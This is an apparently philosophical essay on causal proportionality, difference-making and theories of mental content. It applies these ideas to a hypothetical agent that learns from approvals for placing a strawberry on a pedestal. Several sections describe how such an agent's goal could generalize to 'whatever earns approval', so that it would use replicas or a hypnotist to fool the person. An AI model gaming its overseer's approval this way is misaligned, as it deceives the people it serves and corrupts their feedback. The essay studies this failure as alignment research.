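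As with the barometer, observed rates can be misleading. If one farm delivers only on Mondays, when the person is tired, the records may show a lower approval rate for its berries. Placing berries from both farms on randomly chosen days would remove the difference.

Besides being neater, the coarsest such variable is more informative. Among claims with definite effects, the more general one carries more information, even though it mentions less detail. For example, if any strawberry wins approval 95% of the time and anything else 5% of the time, then replacing this farm's strawberry with a banana would lower the chance of approval, but the claim about this farm's strawberry doesn't imply the general one.

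### How much loss to accept

Exact equality is demanding. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a reply to Woodward, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo argue that people often choose causal descriptions that fail to meet it. Suppose that smoking 20 Marlboros a day for ten years carried a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking as many cigarettes of another brand. A strict test would distinguish between the brands. But someone who wants to avoid lung cancer will not smoke either brand, and needs to know only that smoking causes lung cancer. People accept a loss of information in return for a simpler description, which Kinney and Lombrozo call lossy compression.

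They knew of no study that had directly tested this for general causal claims, but they cited related findings. In a 2013 experiment by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, people who had to explain why items belonged to a category tended to rely on one feature that fitted most of the items rather than an awkward disjunction that fitted them all.

Suppose a quarter of the objects in the strawberry room are ripe strawberries, a quarter are pale strawberries and half are something else, and the person approves of 97%, 93% and 5% of them respectively. One way to compare descriptions is by mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect. The three-way description carries about 0.717 bits of information about her approval, and "strawberry or not" carries about 0.714. Merging ripe with pale therefore loses about 0.003 bits per object, less than half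 of one per cent of the information. If the distinction took ten extra bits to state, a learner of the kind described earlier would need about 3,200 labels before using it saved that many bits.

In a comment on Kinney and Lombrozo's post, Woodward replies that he had a different case in mind, in which compression loses practically nothing. For example, the temperature and pressure of a dilute gas capture almost everything about its molecules that matters to its other large-scale properties. He finds it plausible that people also accept some loss in exchange for more compression, but doubts that there is one objectively correct rule for how much loss to accept.

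Kinney proposes a rule that depends on the decision at hand. If someone would pay no more to learn the exact brand of cigarette than to learn whether the patient smokes, the coarser variable is good enough. Applying a rule like this would require knowing the people's purposes, which can't be inferred from the approvals. Someone who wants to eat the strawberry cares whether it is ripe, while someone who needs it as a stage prop may not. The 93% rate for pale strawberries doesn't measure how much anyone minds getting one, because it only measures how recognizable they are.

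### Runaway disjunctions

A preference for generality can also go too far. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober consider a quantity Y that depends on another quantity X, where X = 3 and X = 22 both make Y equal 6. Under parsimony, a cause must include nothing beyond what its effect needs, so "X = 3" is too specific and the cause should be "X = 3 or 22". Yet if X was 3, it seems true that X = 3 caused Y = 6, and Woodward agrees in *Proportionality*. Dropping parsimony accommodates the example, but Rubenstein points out that it also seems to remove any preference for general causes over specific ones.

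Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's earlier version can't deliver that preference either. The argument relies on a careful choice of alternatives. If a variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan, Sophie pecks at one and not the other, so each value of the cause matches one value of the effect, just as with red and not red. A similar pair is available for any effect. In the strawberry room, "strawberry from this farm or banana" would do as well as "strawberry or not".

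The natural reply is to require exhaustiveness, but this favours descriptions that are too broad. It does favour "red or not red", which covers crimson, green and purple, over "scarlet or cyan", which covers only two colours. But suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. Then "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" covers more of the ways to produce a peck than "a red target", so by this standard it should be better still. Franklin-Hall also gives an ecological example, in which ecologists explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. The exhaustive alternative is that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. Nobody would offer this as an explanation, because it gives so little information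 about what happened.

Woodward also values stability, meaning that a causal relation holds across many background conditions. This might seem to favour shorter descriptions such as "red", because the disjunction depends on more conditions. Red targets work only in the light, and food may work only if its smell reaches the pigeon. Franklin-Hall answers by writing each condition into the disjunction, giving "a red target in the light, or food whose smell can reach the pigeon", and so on through every circumstance in which the pigeon would peck. The result is perfectly stable, but giving that description is close to saying that the pigeon pecked because something happened that makes it peck. Molière's doctor gives the same kind of explanation when he says that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue".

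The same process can move a description from one link in the causal chain to the next. Rubenstein notes that if any condition C entails counts as a more general version of C, we can always combine a cause with one of its later effects. Suppose a thrown rock breaks a window. "The rock was thrown or it hit the window" is more general than "the rock was thrown" and screens it off, because a rock that hit the window without being thrown would also have broken it. Similarly, "a strawberry is on the pedestal" can be broadened to "a strawberry is on the pedestal or the person has the visual experience of one". She would still approve if she had the experience without the strawberry, so the strawberry is no longer required for her approval. The broader description now includes a later link, so an error about how specific the cause should be has become an error about where it is in the chain.

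### Ways to limit the disjunction

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends Woodward by comparing what each explanation conveys about possible interventions. Making the target cyan is one way of making it not red, so the explanation in terms of red conveys everything that the explanation in terms of scarlet and cyan does, and more. Nobody was feeding or tickling the pigeon, so changing the colour alone would have prevented the peck. The explanation in terms of red conveys this, but the disjunctive explanation doesn't, because it allows that a tickle caused the peck.

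Blanchard therefore counts exhaustiveness as a virtue only among mutually exclusive alternatives. A target can't be both scarlet and cyan, but a pigeon can look at a red target while eating. A further principle ranks "red" above the disjunction, because mentioning food and tickling wrongly suggests that stopping them might have prevented the peck.

In the strawberry room, this would exclude "a strawberry is there, or a hypnotist has convinced her that one is", since the hypnotist could be at work with or without a strawberry. A plastic berry is harder to exclude, because it can't occupy the same spot as a real one. Blanchard also limits the argument to explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, Blanchard thinks a list of all the possible causes is a good answer. An agent that learns from hundreds of approvals is closer to asking the general question, "What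 makes her approve?", and for that question the repair gives it no reason to choose strawberries alone over a list of causes.

Another way to limit disjunctions is to require causes to be reasonably natural. Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, describes several measures of naturalness. One is the length of a condition's definition in a language whose basic words name only fundamental properties. Another is how much else the condition explains. If Dougie puts on a hat because his calendar shows that it is Friday, that fact also explains his good mood and his trip to the liquor store. "The calendar shows Friday, or a burglar is forcing him to wear a hat at gunpoint" explains little besides the hat. This second measure would suit the strawberry room, because a strawberry on the pedestal explains the smell and the juice stain as well as the approval, whereas "a strawberry or a hypnotist"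 explains little but the approval.

Naturalness doesn't always give the right answer. Rubenstein notes that "Socrates drank some poison" seems no less natural than "Socrates drank hemlock", so naturalness doesn't explain why the hemlock is at least as good a cause. Naturalness can also depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose a pigeon has been trained to peck at red and at yellow, and physicists discover that all red and yellow things share some microscopic feature. "Red or yellow" would become more natural, but it would explain the pecking no better if the pigeon's eyes didn't respond to that feature. Franklin-Hall also worries that if philosophers just take their natural variables from science, their account will add little to a report of what scientists already do.

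Some philosophers instead require cohesion, meaning that the different ways a cause can occur should resemble one another. Red things form a connected region in the space of colours, while red targets and chin tickles have little in common. Strevens bases the resemblance on fundamental physics and applies it to the process that leads to the effect. Rubenstein bases it on the higher-level laws that involve the property. A wax strawberry looks like a real one but differs greatly in its biology, so cohesion can't exclude the wax until someone decides which resemblance counts.

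Woodward suggests choosing variables the way scientists do. They use separate variables for things that they can change independently and that work through different pathways. On this view, food, tickling and colour belong in three separate variables, and strawberries and hypnotists belong in two. Rubenstein replies that the proposal still needs a precise account of what counts as one pathway or one intervention.

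Vaassen instead keeps only half of Yablo's test, requiring that a cause be enough for its effect but dropping the requirement that nothing more general would do. Dougie wears his hat every weekday, so "it was a weekday" screens off "it was Friday", yet both seem to cause him to wear it. Similarly, Socrates died because he drank hemlock, even though other poisons would have killed him. So being too specific doesn't seem to disqualify a cause. Being too general does, because if Dougie wears his boots only on Fridays, it is false that its being a weekday caused him to wear them. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, goes further and calls the demand for proportional causes a bug.

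On the halfway version, "strawberry" and "strawberry from this farm" both qualify as causes of the approval, but "fruit" does not. A disjunction can no longer disqualify "strawberry", since being more general gives it no advantage. But the disjunction also qualifies if each of its options is enough for approval, so Vaassen still needs naturalness to exclude it. The halfway version also gives an agent no reason to choose strawberries in general over strawberries from one farm as its goal, and an agent with the narrower goal would leave the pedestal empty when that farm had a bad harvest.

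### When the description becomes a goal

An overly general explanation is useless, but an agent can easily act on an overly general goal. Suppose an agent starts with "a strawberry is on the pedestal" and keeps generalizing as long as the result still guarantees approval. It first adds strawberries from other farms, which is what the people would want. If nothing limits the alternatives it can add, the same reasoning leads it to add using a hypnotist, and then anything else that would convince the person giving approval. Its goal becomes "whatever earns approval", so it can choose the easiest option, whether or not that involves a strawberry.

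A preference for simple descriptions may not prevent this. The disjunction is very long when written out as a list, but an agent with a good model of the person can state it in a few words, as it can the earlier hypothesis about her judgement.

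## Difference-making: what it settles along a chain and what it leaves open

A test closely related to Yablo's asks whether the effect comes and goes with the cause. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, count F as a difference-maker for G when two conditionals are true:

1. In every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
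2. In every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

In their example, the possible doses of a drug are 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, and any dose of at least 150 mg cures patients. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "More than 50 mg" fails the first conditional, because patients who take 100 mg don't recover. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because patients who take 200 mg also recover. "At least 150 mg" passes both. In a strawberry room without replicas, the results match those of Yablo's test. "Fruit" fails the first conditional, "strawberry from this farm" fails the second, and "strawberry" passes both.

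### When a general cause excludes a specific one

List and Menzies developed this account for a dispute about the mind. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had argued that if a brain state is enough to produce a movement, the mental state that rests on it can't also be a cause of the movement. List and Menzies's counterexample draws on work at Caltech, where researchers recorded neurons in monkeys and used the average firing rates to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many different sequences of individual firings can produce the same average, and so realize the same intention. Suppose one such sequence occurs and the monkey reaches for a piece of fruit. Without that exact sequence, another would have realized the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit. So the intention satisfies both conditionals, but the exact sequence doesn't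 satisfy the second.

They prove that a general cause excludes its more specific realizer in this way exactly when the general cause makes a difference and the effect would still occur under some small change in how that cause is realized. The proof assumes only that the specific condition never occurs without the general one, so it also applies to "strawberry from this farm" and "strawberry". If a berry from another farm would have taken this one's place and been approved, "strawberry" excludes "strawberry from this farm".

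The result depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the farm is the only supplier, so that without its berry the pedestal would have been empty. "Strawberry from this farm" then passes the second conditional too, and both descriptions count as difference-makers. A more specific description can also exclude a more general one. If a pigeon pecks only at crimson, "crimson" makes the difference and "red" doesn't. List and Menzies think that scientists in fields such as psychology usually expect a causal claim to hold even when the cause is realized differently. An agent that had encountered only one supplier would need to have that expectation already, because it wouldn't learn it from its training cases.

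### The level at which people generalize

The two conditionals are all-or-nothing. Psychologists use a graded measure, the contrast, which is the effect's frequency with the cause minus its frequency without:

contrast = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

The contrast of a cause is the difference between how often the effect occurs with the cause and how often it occurs without it, a measure Liljeholm and Cheng (2007) trace to work by Jenkins and Ward in 1965. *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes* (Lien and Cheng, 2000) proposes that people represent a cause at the level of generality where its contrast is highest. In the case of lung cancer, "inhaling fumes" has a lower contrast than "smoking" because it includes inhaling steam, which lowers the cancer rate among the exposed. "Smoking Virginia Slims" also has a lower contrast, because it leaves smokers of other brands in the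 comparison group and so raises the rate there.

To test this, they asked 96 students to imagine applying for a job with a gardener and working out what made his plants bloom. The gardener had fed different substances to groups of ten plants and left ten plants unfed. The students saw pictures of the substances, which varied in colour and shape. For half the students, cool colours made plants bloom, and for the other half, irregular shapes did. Nobody told them which feature mattered or how broadly to describe it, but the contrast was highest at one level of description.

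| How broadly the feature is described | Contrast when colour mattered | Contrast when shape mattered |
|---|---|---|
| One shade, or one variant of a shape | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| One colour, or one type of shape | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Warm or cool, regular or irregular | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Any colour, or any shape | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The students then sorted new substances by what they thought caused blooming. One substance had an irregular shape of a type they hadn't seen before. In the shape group, 69% put it with another irregular substance of a different type and colour, although a substance of exactly its own colour was available, compared with 6% of the colour group. The result was weaker for a substance with a new warm colour, which 56% of the colour group matched to a different warm colour and 42% to a substance of the same shape. When 20 other students sorted the pictures by similarity, none began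 by separating warm from cool colours or regular from irregular shapes, so the categories weren't simply the most visually obvious ones.

What participants had learned also affected how they judged a confounded case. A friend of the gardener fed a new substance, warm in colour and irregular in shape, to five plants in a distant country, and four bloomed. Every plant there received the substance, so the new surroundings might have been responsible. Participants rated, from −4 to 4, whether it would make most plants bloom back in the gardener's yard. The shape group was confident that it would, while the colour group's average was reliably below zero for only one of the three substances tested. In a second experiment, with 56 students, each plant received two substances at once. The students recommended the substance that fitted the rule they had learned, with average ratings of 2.4 to 2.9,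 and rated the other between −0.5 and −2.4 on average. These ratings come only from students who had sorted the relevant item as intended, so they show how people use a general rule once they have found it, but not how reliably people find it.

The students worked out for themselves at what level to describe the cause, but they were given the effect. Lien and Cheng stipulate that the effect must be fixed before anyone can compute a contrast. The students never saw a flower. They saw a black dot on a card and knew from the cover story that it meant a plant had bloomed. An agent that learns from button presses has no cover story to explain what a press stands for.

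### What replicas do to the contrast

Suppose the person in the strawberry room has judged 40 objects: 10 strawberries from one farm, 10 other strawberries, 10 other fruits and 10 objects that aren't fruit. She approved of every strawberry and nothing else. Then the agent learns to make replicas and shows her 10, and she approves of them all.

| Description | Contrast before the replicas | Contrast after the replicas |
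|---|---|---|
| Farm strawberry | 10/10 − 10/30 = 0.67 | 10/10 − 20/40 = 0.50 |
| Strawberry | 20/20 − 0/20 = 1 | 20/20 − 10/30 = 0.67 |
| Fruit | 20/30 − 0/10 = 0.67 | 20/30 − 10/20 = 0.17 |
| Looks like a strawberry | 20/20 − 0/20 = 1 | 30/30 − 0/20 = 1 |

Before the replicas are introduced, contrast picks out the right level of detail among the first three descriptions, but "strawberry" ties with "looks like a strawberry". The replicas break the tie in favour of "looks like a strawberry". Even one approved replica would do this, since "strawberry" would then score 0.95. If she had caught all ten replicas, "strawberry" would have scored 1 and "looks like a strawberry" 0.67. The result changes because the agent's new option adds cases to the comparison, although the strawberries and what the people wanted remain the same.

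One could resist this result because Lien and Cheng compute contrasts while holding other causes of the effect constant. If a replica is a different cause of approval, it should be kept out of the comparison, and "strawberry" still scores 1. If it is another instance of the same cause, it belongs in the comparison, and appearance has the higher contrast. But we were supposed to use the contrast to determine whether replicas and strawberries are the same cause.

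Cheng and Novick (1992), in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, call the events over which people compute a contrast the focal set, and hold that context determines it. Touborg (2022), as summarized on PhilArchive, similarly relativizes proportionality to a domain of events, to defend it against everyday causal claims that seem too specific. This is difficult to apply to the agent because the domain grows with its abilities. A designer who wants "strawberry" to remain the selected cause has to exclude replicas from the domain in advance, or make sure that the person detects them.

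### Ties along the chain

The candidates so far have been descriptions of what is on the pedestal. List and Menzies limit their exclusion principle to competitors of this kind, noting that many conditions at different times in a causal chain can be causes of the same effect. Suppose that whenever a strawberry is on the pedestal, the person sees it, judges it correctly and presses the button, and that otherwise she does none of these. The strawberry, the sight of it and the judgement then all satisfy both conditionals, and each has a contrast of 1. The purchase does too, if someone always carries the berry to the pedestal.

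Difference-making rules out some early events. In an example from *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he pushes the detonator with his left. The bite makes a difference to which hand he uses but none to the explosion. Similarly, a jammed right gripper might lead the agent to place the strawberry with its left one, but the jam makes no difference to the approval. Difference-making therefore excludes events that the button press doesn't depend on, but it can't distinguish among the remaining links in the chain.

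When each link in a chain always produces the next, we can't separate their effects by holding one fixed while varying another. Lien and Cheng illustrate this with ants that migrate to higher ground before storms. If ants always migrate when air pressure is low, nobody observes low pressure without migrating ants, so the contrast between storms with and without migration at constant low pressure is undefined. People still deny that ants cause storms because, Lien and Cheng argue, they have learned more general facts about what moves large masses of air, and ants don't fit them. Such general knowledge would also rule out the pixels in the agent's webcam, which vary with the strawberry but can't push a button. It doesn't help to choose between the strawberry and the judgement, because both cause the press.

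Once errors occur, the later link wins on contrast, as it did on predictive accuracy. If the strawberry affects the press only through her judgement, the contrasts multiply:

contrast(strawberry, press) = contrast(strawberry, judgement) × contrast(judgement, press)

With the error rates from the screening-off example, her judgement's contrast for the press is 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97, and the strawberry's is (0.95 − 0.05) × 0.97, or about 0.87. Because no contrast exceeds 1, an earlier link's contrast on a single path can equal a later link's but never exceed it.

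### Stability and irrelevance

Perhaps the better cause is the one whose connection to the effect holds under more changes in the background. List and Menzies borrow two examples from David Lewis. In the first, someone fires a large bullet at a person at point-blank range, and the victim will die under almost any circumstances. In the second, Lewis imagines writing a reference that wins one candidate a job. A rival therefore moves to a distant city, where she marries and has descendants, one of whom eventually dies. Without the letter that descendant would never have lived or died, but we hesitate to say that the letter caused the death. The connection would have broken if the rival had left a party a little earlier and never met her husband.

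Long causal chains tend to break when circumstances change, so stability also favours later links. If the strawberry affects the button press only through the judgement that there is a strawberry, then the judgement makes a difference whenever the strawberry does. The converse doesn't hold. In the dark, an unseen strawberry makes no difference to whether the button is pressed, but the judgement still does.

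Having several routes changes this a little. Suppose the person can recognize a strawberry by sight or by smell. In the dark, she approves on the smell alone, so the strawberry still makes the difference even though the sight of it doesn't. The strawberry is then more stable than either sensation. Her judgement, where the two routes meet, is at least as stable as the strawberry, so stability can be a reason to choose the strawberry over what she sees, but not over what she judges. Using stability also requires a decision about which changes count, which List and Menzies, following Woodward, leave to context. Economists, for instance, sometimes expect a causal relation to survive changes in relative costs, and geneticists usually expect one to survive changes in the environment. In the strawberry room, someone has to decide whether the arrival of a replica is a change in the background.

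Another possible tie-breaker is conditional irrelevance. A variable is conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing it makes no further difference once an intervention has fixed a second variable. Woodward uses this idea to explain when we can ignore detail. It works well for choosing the grain of a description. Once we fix that a strawberry is on the pedestal, changing the farm it came from makes no difference to the approval. Along the causal chain, it breaks the tie even if the chain never fails, because it relies on interventions instead of observed cases. As with screening off, her judgement makes the strawberry irrelevant to the press, but not the reverse. So the rule that correctly discards the farm also discards the strawberry, and applying it again discards her judgement in favour of the nerve impulse that moves her finger.

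*Causal Proportionality as an Ontic and Epistemic Concept* (Harbecke, 2021) distinguishes two requirements that might seem to match grain and position. Vertical proportionality requires causes and effects to have a similar amount of detail, and applies to different descriptions of what happens at one place and time. Horizontal proportionality requires a cause to be sufficient for its effect without containing surplus events. If a hand knocks over a wine glass, the hand's movement meets this requirement, but the state of the whole universe at that moment doesn't, because it includes events such as a concert in Tokyo. Harbecke argues that neither requirement implies the other.

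Despite its name, horizontal proportionality doesn't determine which link in the chain to choose. Neither the strawberry's being on the pedestal nor the person's judgement that there is a strawberry contains any surplus. If we combine them into one larger cause, "there is a strawberry and she judges that there is", half of it is redundant when the chain never fails, but the requirement doesn't determine which half to drop. Both halves may still belong in the goal, since people might care both about having a strawberry and about the person not being deceived.

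### Choosing the effect

All of these results take the button press as the effect. Suppose the effect is instead the juice stain on the pedestal. If we fix the strawberry, changing the person's judgement makes no difference to the stain, so conditional irrelevance now discards the judgement and keeps the strawberry. The contrast scores change too. If only the strawberries leave red juice among the 50 objects that include the replicas, "strawberry" scores 1 and "looks like a strawberry" scores 0.67. Choosing an effect that branches off at the pedestal therefore leads difference-making to select the link at the pedestal, but difference-making gives no reason to care about juice stains rather than button presses.

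The effect also determines how finely to describe the cause. *Constructing Causal Stories* gives the example of a dimmer, whose continuous settings suit a dimmable bulb but are too fine for a bulb that can only be on or off. In Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a 32-pound picture falls from a hook that can hold 20 pounds. The proportional cause of the fall is that the picture weighs more than 20 pounds. Different thresholds are useful for explaining whether someone can lift the picture or what it costs to ship.

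Hitchcock's remedy is to split the explanation into the exact weight and a separate equation describing how falling depends on weight. We can then use the same variable for lifting and shipping, instead of inventing a new one for each effect. Hitchcock doubts that experiments such as Lien and Cheng's reveal whether people think in this format. Woodward replies that the format captures the dependence equally well, but that we still have to decide how finely to measure the weight. An agent could similarly store a detailed description of each object, with separate equations for its taste, its price and the person's approval. It would then not confuse strawberries with things that look like them, but it would still need to know which of those equations its goal concerns.

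Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, ask how specifically to describe the effect of a given cause. For a cause, they follow causal feature learning and choose the coarsest description that has definite effects. For an effect, they choose the finest instead. So if scarlet food makes a pigeon peck, "pecking" describes the effect better than "touching the food".

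There may be no single finest description. Suppose four outcomes have probabilities of either 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, depending on details the cause leaves out. Merging the first outcome with the second and the third with the fourth gives 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases. So does merging the first with the third and the second with the fourth. Neither of these descriptions is finer than the other. The finest description can also include distinctions that the cause doesn't control. If the person uses her right thumb twice as often as her left, regardless of what is on the pedestal, there is some reason to ignore which thumb she uses.

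Eberhardt and colleagues don't discuss goals, but their two rules conflict when we apply them to the strawberry room. A strawberry's being on the pedestal is both an effect of the agent's action and a cause of the approval. The best description is "a strawberry" when we treat it as a cause of approval, but "a strawberry from this farm, on its side" when we treat it as an effect of fetching a berry from one farm and setting it down on its side. An agent that took its goal to be whatever its successful actions had brought about, described as finely as possible, would keep details that made no difference to the approval.

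### When success comes by the wrong route

Difference-making might still help detect deviant causal chains, in which the right cause produces the right result by the wrong route. In an example from Christopher Peacocke, a man who has taken a hallucinogen stands among redwood trees. Their scent gives him a vivid image of redwoods that happens to match the scene. The trees cause the image, but he doesn't see them.

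McDonnell argues in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* that such cases violate proportionality. The image didn't require that exact arrangement of trees, since other arrangements or a synthetic scent would have produced the same image. McDonnell treats a case from Donald Davidson similarly. A climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he lets go without meaning to. Any thought of deliberately harming someone would have unnerved him, so the details about the rope were unnecessary.

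In a similar case in the strawberry room, a strawberry lies under a cloth on the pedestal, and its weight closes a switch that projects a picture of a strawberry into the air. The person sees the picture and presses the button. The strawberry caused the press, but a pebble of the same weight would have caused it too. "Strawberry" is therefore too specific a cause, and McDonnell's test correctly identifies the route as deviant.

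But ordinary success can fail the same test. When the person looks straight at a real strawberry and approves, she would also have approved of a good replica, so "strawberry" is again more specific than the effect requires. To call the first route deviant and the second normal, we would have to count pebbles, but not replicas, as relevant alternatives.

Another of McDonnell's examples concerns a cause's position in the causal chain. An earthquake in Japan knocks a newspaper off a stand. Steve reads the headline, "Earthquake in Japan!", and correctly believes that there has just been an earthquake, but the newspaper is 30 years old. McDonnell says that the proportional cause of the belief is the paper's falling, not the earthquake, because Steve would have read the paper however it had fallen. The paper's falling is a later link in the chain, not a more general version of the earthquake. By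 the same reasoning, the person's visual experience would replace the strawberry as the cause of her approval even in the normal case, since she would have approved however the experience had come about.

McDonnell doubts that proportionality is a condition on causation itself, because of cases like Socrates and the hemlock, and so suggests only that a theory of perception, action or knowledge can still require proportional causes. Keil is more pessimistic. *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* defends Davidson's view that trying to specify the right sort of causal history is hopeless.

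Even if a test of this kind succeeded, we would still have to specify where the route should start. A theory of perception supplies that starting point, because it concerns the scene in front of the viewer. When the agent's robot presses the button in the strawberry room, its arm movement is neither too specific nor too general a cause of the press. The route is wrong only because the people wanted it to start with a strawberry.

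## How theories of mental content pick a distant cause

A theory of perception has to explain why a perceptual state is about something in the world and not about a later event on the way to the brain. Philosophers often use the toad as an example. When a worm crawls past, the T5(2) cells in the toad's midbrain become active, and the toad snaps. The activity seems to represent the worm, but the worm affects the cells only through the light it reflects, the image on the toad's retina and signals in the optic nerve. The distality problem is to explain why the activity represents the worm and not the retinal image.

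The crudest causal theory holds that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. This doesn't choose between the worm and the image, because both reliably cause the state. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* introduces the problem with Karen Neander's theory, which adds biological function. Philosophers in this tradition usually hold that a thing's function is roughly what natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, selected things of its type for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, function is attractive because a theory of representation has to allow for error, and things can fail to perform their functions. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin, for example, still has the function of secreting it. For Neander, the activity represents worms if some mechanism in the toad has the function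 of producing it in response to worms.

The trouble is that the mechanism has several such functions. The toad's visual system responds to worms by responding to patterns of light. According to Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Neander accepts that if evolution selected a system for doing one thing by doing another, it selected the system for both.

### Which thing, and which property of it

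People who agree that the cells represent the thing crawling past still disagree about whether they represent it as a worm, as food, or as a small, elongated object moving along its longest axis. Neander favours the last, arguing that a strip of cardboard with the right shape and motion would set off the cells, while food without them would not.

Garson treats this as separate from the distality problem, and it is again a choice of grain. Neander's test favours how a thing looks over what it is, as the contrast scores did once the person had approved of replicas. But all three candidates, including the cardboard answer, describe an object on the ground in front of the toad rather than anything on its retina, so settling which one is right wouldn't solve the distality problem.

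The disjunction problem is about how a belief can be mistaken. Dogs and distant foxes can both cause the same belief. If that belief is about "a dog or a distant fox", someone who takes a distant fox for a dog has made no mistake. Likewise, if the button stood for "a strawberry or a good replica", the person would be right to press it for a plastic strawberry.

### Neander's asymmetry and the red insect

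Neander chooses between the worm and the image by checking which carries information about the other. A worm-shaped image on the toad's retina carries information about a worm, but not the reverse, since the worm might be crawling behind the toad. When only one of two candidates carries information about the other, the state represents the one that the information is about.

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem. His counterexample, as Garson retells it, is an imaginary insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they have evolved to snap only at the red ones. Redness carries information about potassium, and the toad's visual mechanism plausibly has the function of responding to potassium-rich prey. Under the rule, the toad's brain state therefore represents potassium. But Neander also holds that perceptual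 states represent only visible surface properties, so either the rule or that claim has to change.

In the strawberry room, the rule would also pick too distant a cause. A strawberry on the pedestal indicates that someone bought one, but a purchase doesn't indicate that a strawberry is on the pedestal, because the agent may be hoarding strawberries. If the purchase is among the candidates, a learner following the rule would choose it over the strawberry.

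### Dretske's several routes

Fred Dretske's 1986 solution starts by conceding the simplest cases, such as bacteria that steer by an internal magnet and worms with light-sensitive cells under the skin. These creatures have only one way of detecting anything, so we have no principled reason to say that their internal states are about the distant thing rather than the stimulus.

In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either alone produces the same internal state. The state can't be about the visual stimulus or the sound, because each can be absent when the state occurs. The snake is present in both cases, so the state can be about the snake.

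"A snake-like image or a rattle" is also a candidate for what the rat's internal state represents, which is another form of the disjunction problem. Dretske answers that some animals keep learning. If the rat comes to associate a certain smell with rattlesnakes, the smell produces the internal state too, and the two-part list is no longer complete. The list of effective stimuli is finite at any one time, but no finite list stays correct as the rat learns, whereas the description "a snake" remains correct.

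Garson thinks Dretske put this slightly wrong, by implying that the state has one content that changes and another that stays constant, and that only the constant one matters. On Garson's version, content follows function, and the mechanism shared by the species has the function of responding to whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits. No such mechanism has the function of responding to a particular list of stimuli, so the list is never the content.

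That wording invites an objection, though, because "a stimulus that the rat has learned to respond to" is just as constant as "a snake", and it describes the stimuli, not the snake. Dretske's defender can reply that evolution favoured this kind of learning because the recruited stimuli went with snakes. The reply is reasonable for rats, but it relies on the evolutionary purpose of the learning to pick out the snake, and the open-ended list of stimuli shows only that we need such a purpose.

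Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that an appeal to learning fails to establish that misrepresentation is possible. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, sees a persistent tension in theories that base content on an animal's history, because the more determinate they make the content, the harder it is to allow for mistakes. For example, if a rat sometimes learned from coiled ropes as well as snakes, we may not be able to tell from its history alone whether a later response to a rope is an error.

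### Schulte's constancy mechanisms

Schulte keeps Neander's appeal to function but requires that a constancy mechanism produce the representational state. Such a mechanism keeps a representation steady while the sensory stimulation varies, as when a tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it comes towards you. Toads have a constancy mechanism for size. An object 1 cm high may cover 2 degrees of the toad's visual field when far away and 32 degrees when close, yet the T5(2) cells respond in both cases, so what their responses have in common is the worm-like object rather than any single type of retinal image.

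Two further conditions narrow the remaining candidates. The naturalness condition selects the least disjunctive cause, which excludes "this retinal image or that one or that one". Some philosophers also use naturalness to exclude disjunctive causes that proportionality allows. The immediacy condition then selects the latest of the equally natural causes, so the toad represents the insect as red rather than as rich in potassium.

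Garson prefers Dretske's theory for three reasons. First, constancy is only one way for many stimuli to lead to one state, and Schulte's argument for it works equally well for Dretske's broader requirement, which also covers states that combine sight and sound. Second, naturalness looks like a stipulation added to get the right answer, whereas Dretske points out that some animals keep learning. Third, the potassium case isn't a distality problem, because redness and potassium are properties of the same insect. Garson allows that Schulte might only be trying to explain sensory perception, in which case they disagree partly about how much a philosopher should value generality. Schulte (2022) replies in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* that these criticisms fail, and argues against the Dretskean alternative.

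Balthazar raises a difficulty that matters more for training. Suppose a species has a constancy mechanism, but its ancestors lived where conditions never varied, so the object always produced the same stimulation. The stimulation then caused the state as regularly as the object did, so the unused mechanism can't have made the state about the object. The routes from the object to the state have to actually vary during selection. Balthazar also argues, from the psychophysics and chemistry of colour, that some proximal stimulation can be common to all the normal cases even when conditions do vary.

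Schulte designed these conditions for toads, and they would give the wrong result in the strawberry room. The person's judgement is the same on every successful trial, whichever berry she saw and from whatever angle, so it is no more disjunctive than the strawberry. Immediacy would therefore select her judgement over the strawberry, and the button press over both.

### What probabilities alone can't do

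A theory of content might do without function and use only the probabilities of causes and effects. Roche and Sober examine eight basic theories of this kind, two of which are equivalent. Each theory takes as input a set of candidate contents, all of them possible causes of a belief, and the probabilities relating the candidates to the belief and to one another.

| What the belief is about | Can handle the disjunction problem? | Can handle the distality problem? |
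|---|---|---|
| A cause that is certain, given the belief | No | No |
| A cause that makes the belief certain | Yes | No |
| A cause that the belief makes more probable (equivalently, one that makes the belief more probable) | Yes | No |
| The most probable cause, given the belief | No | Yes |
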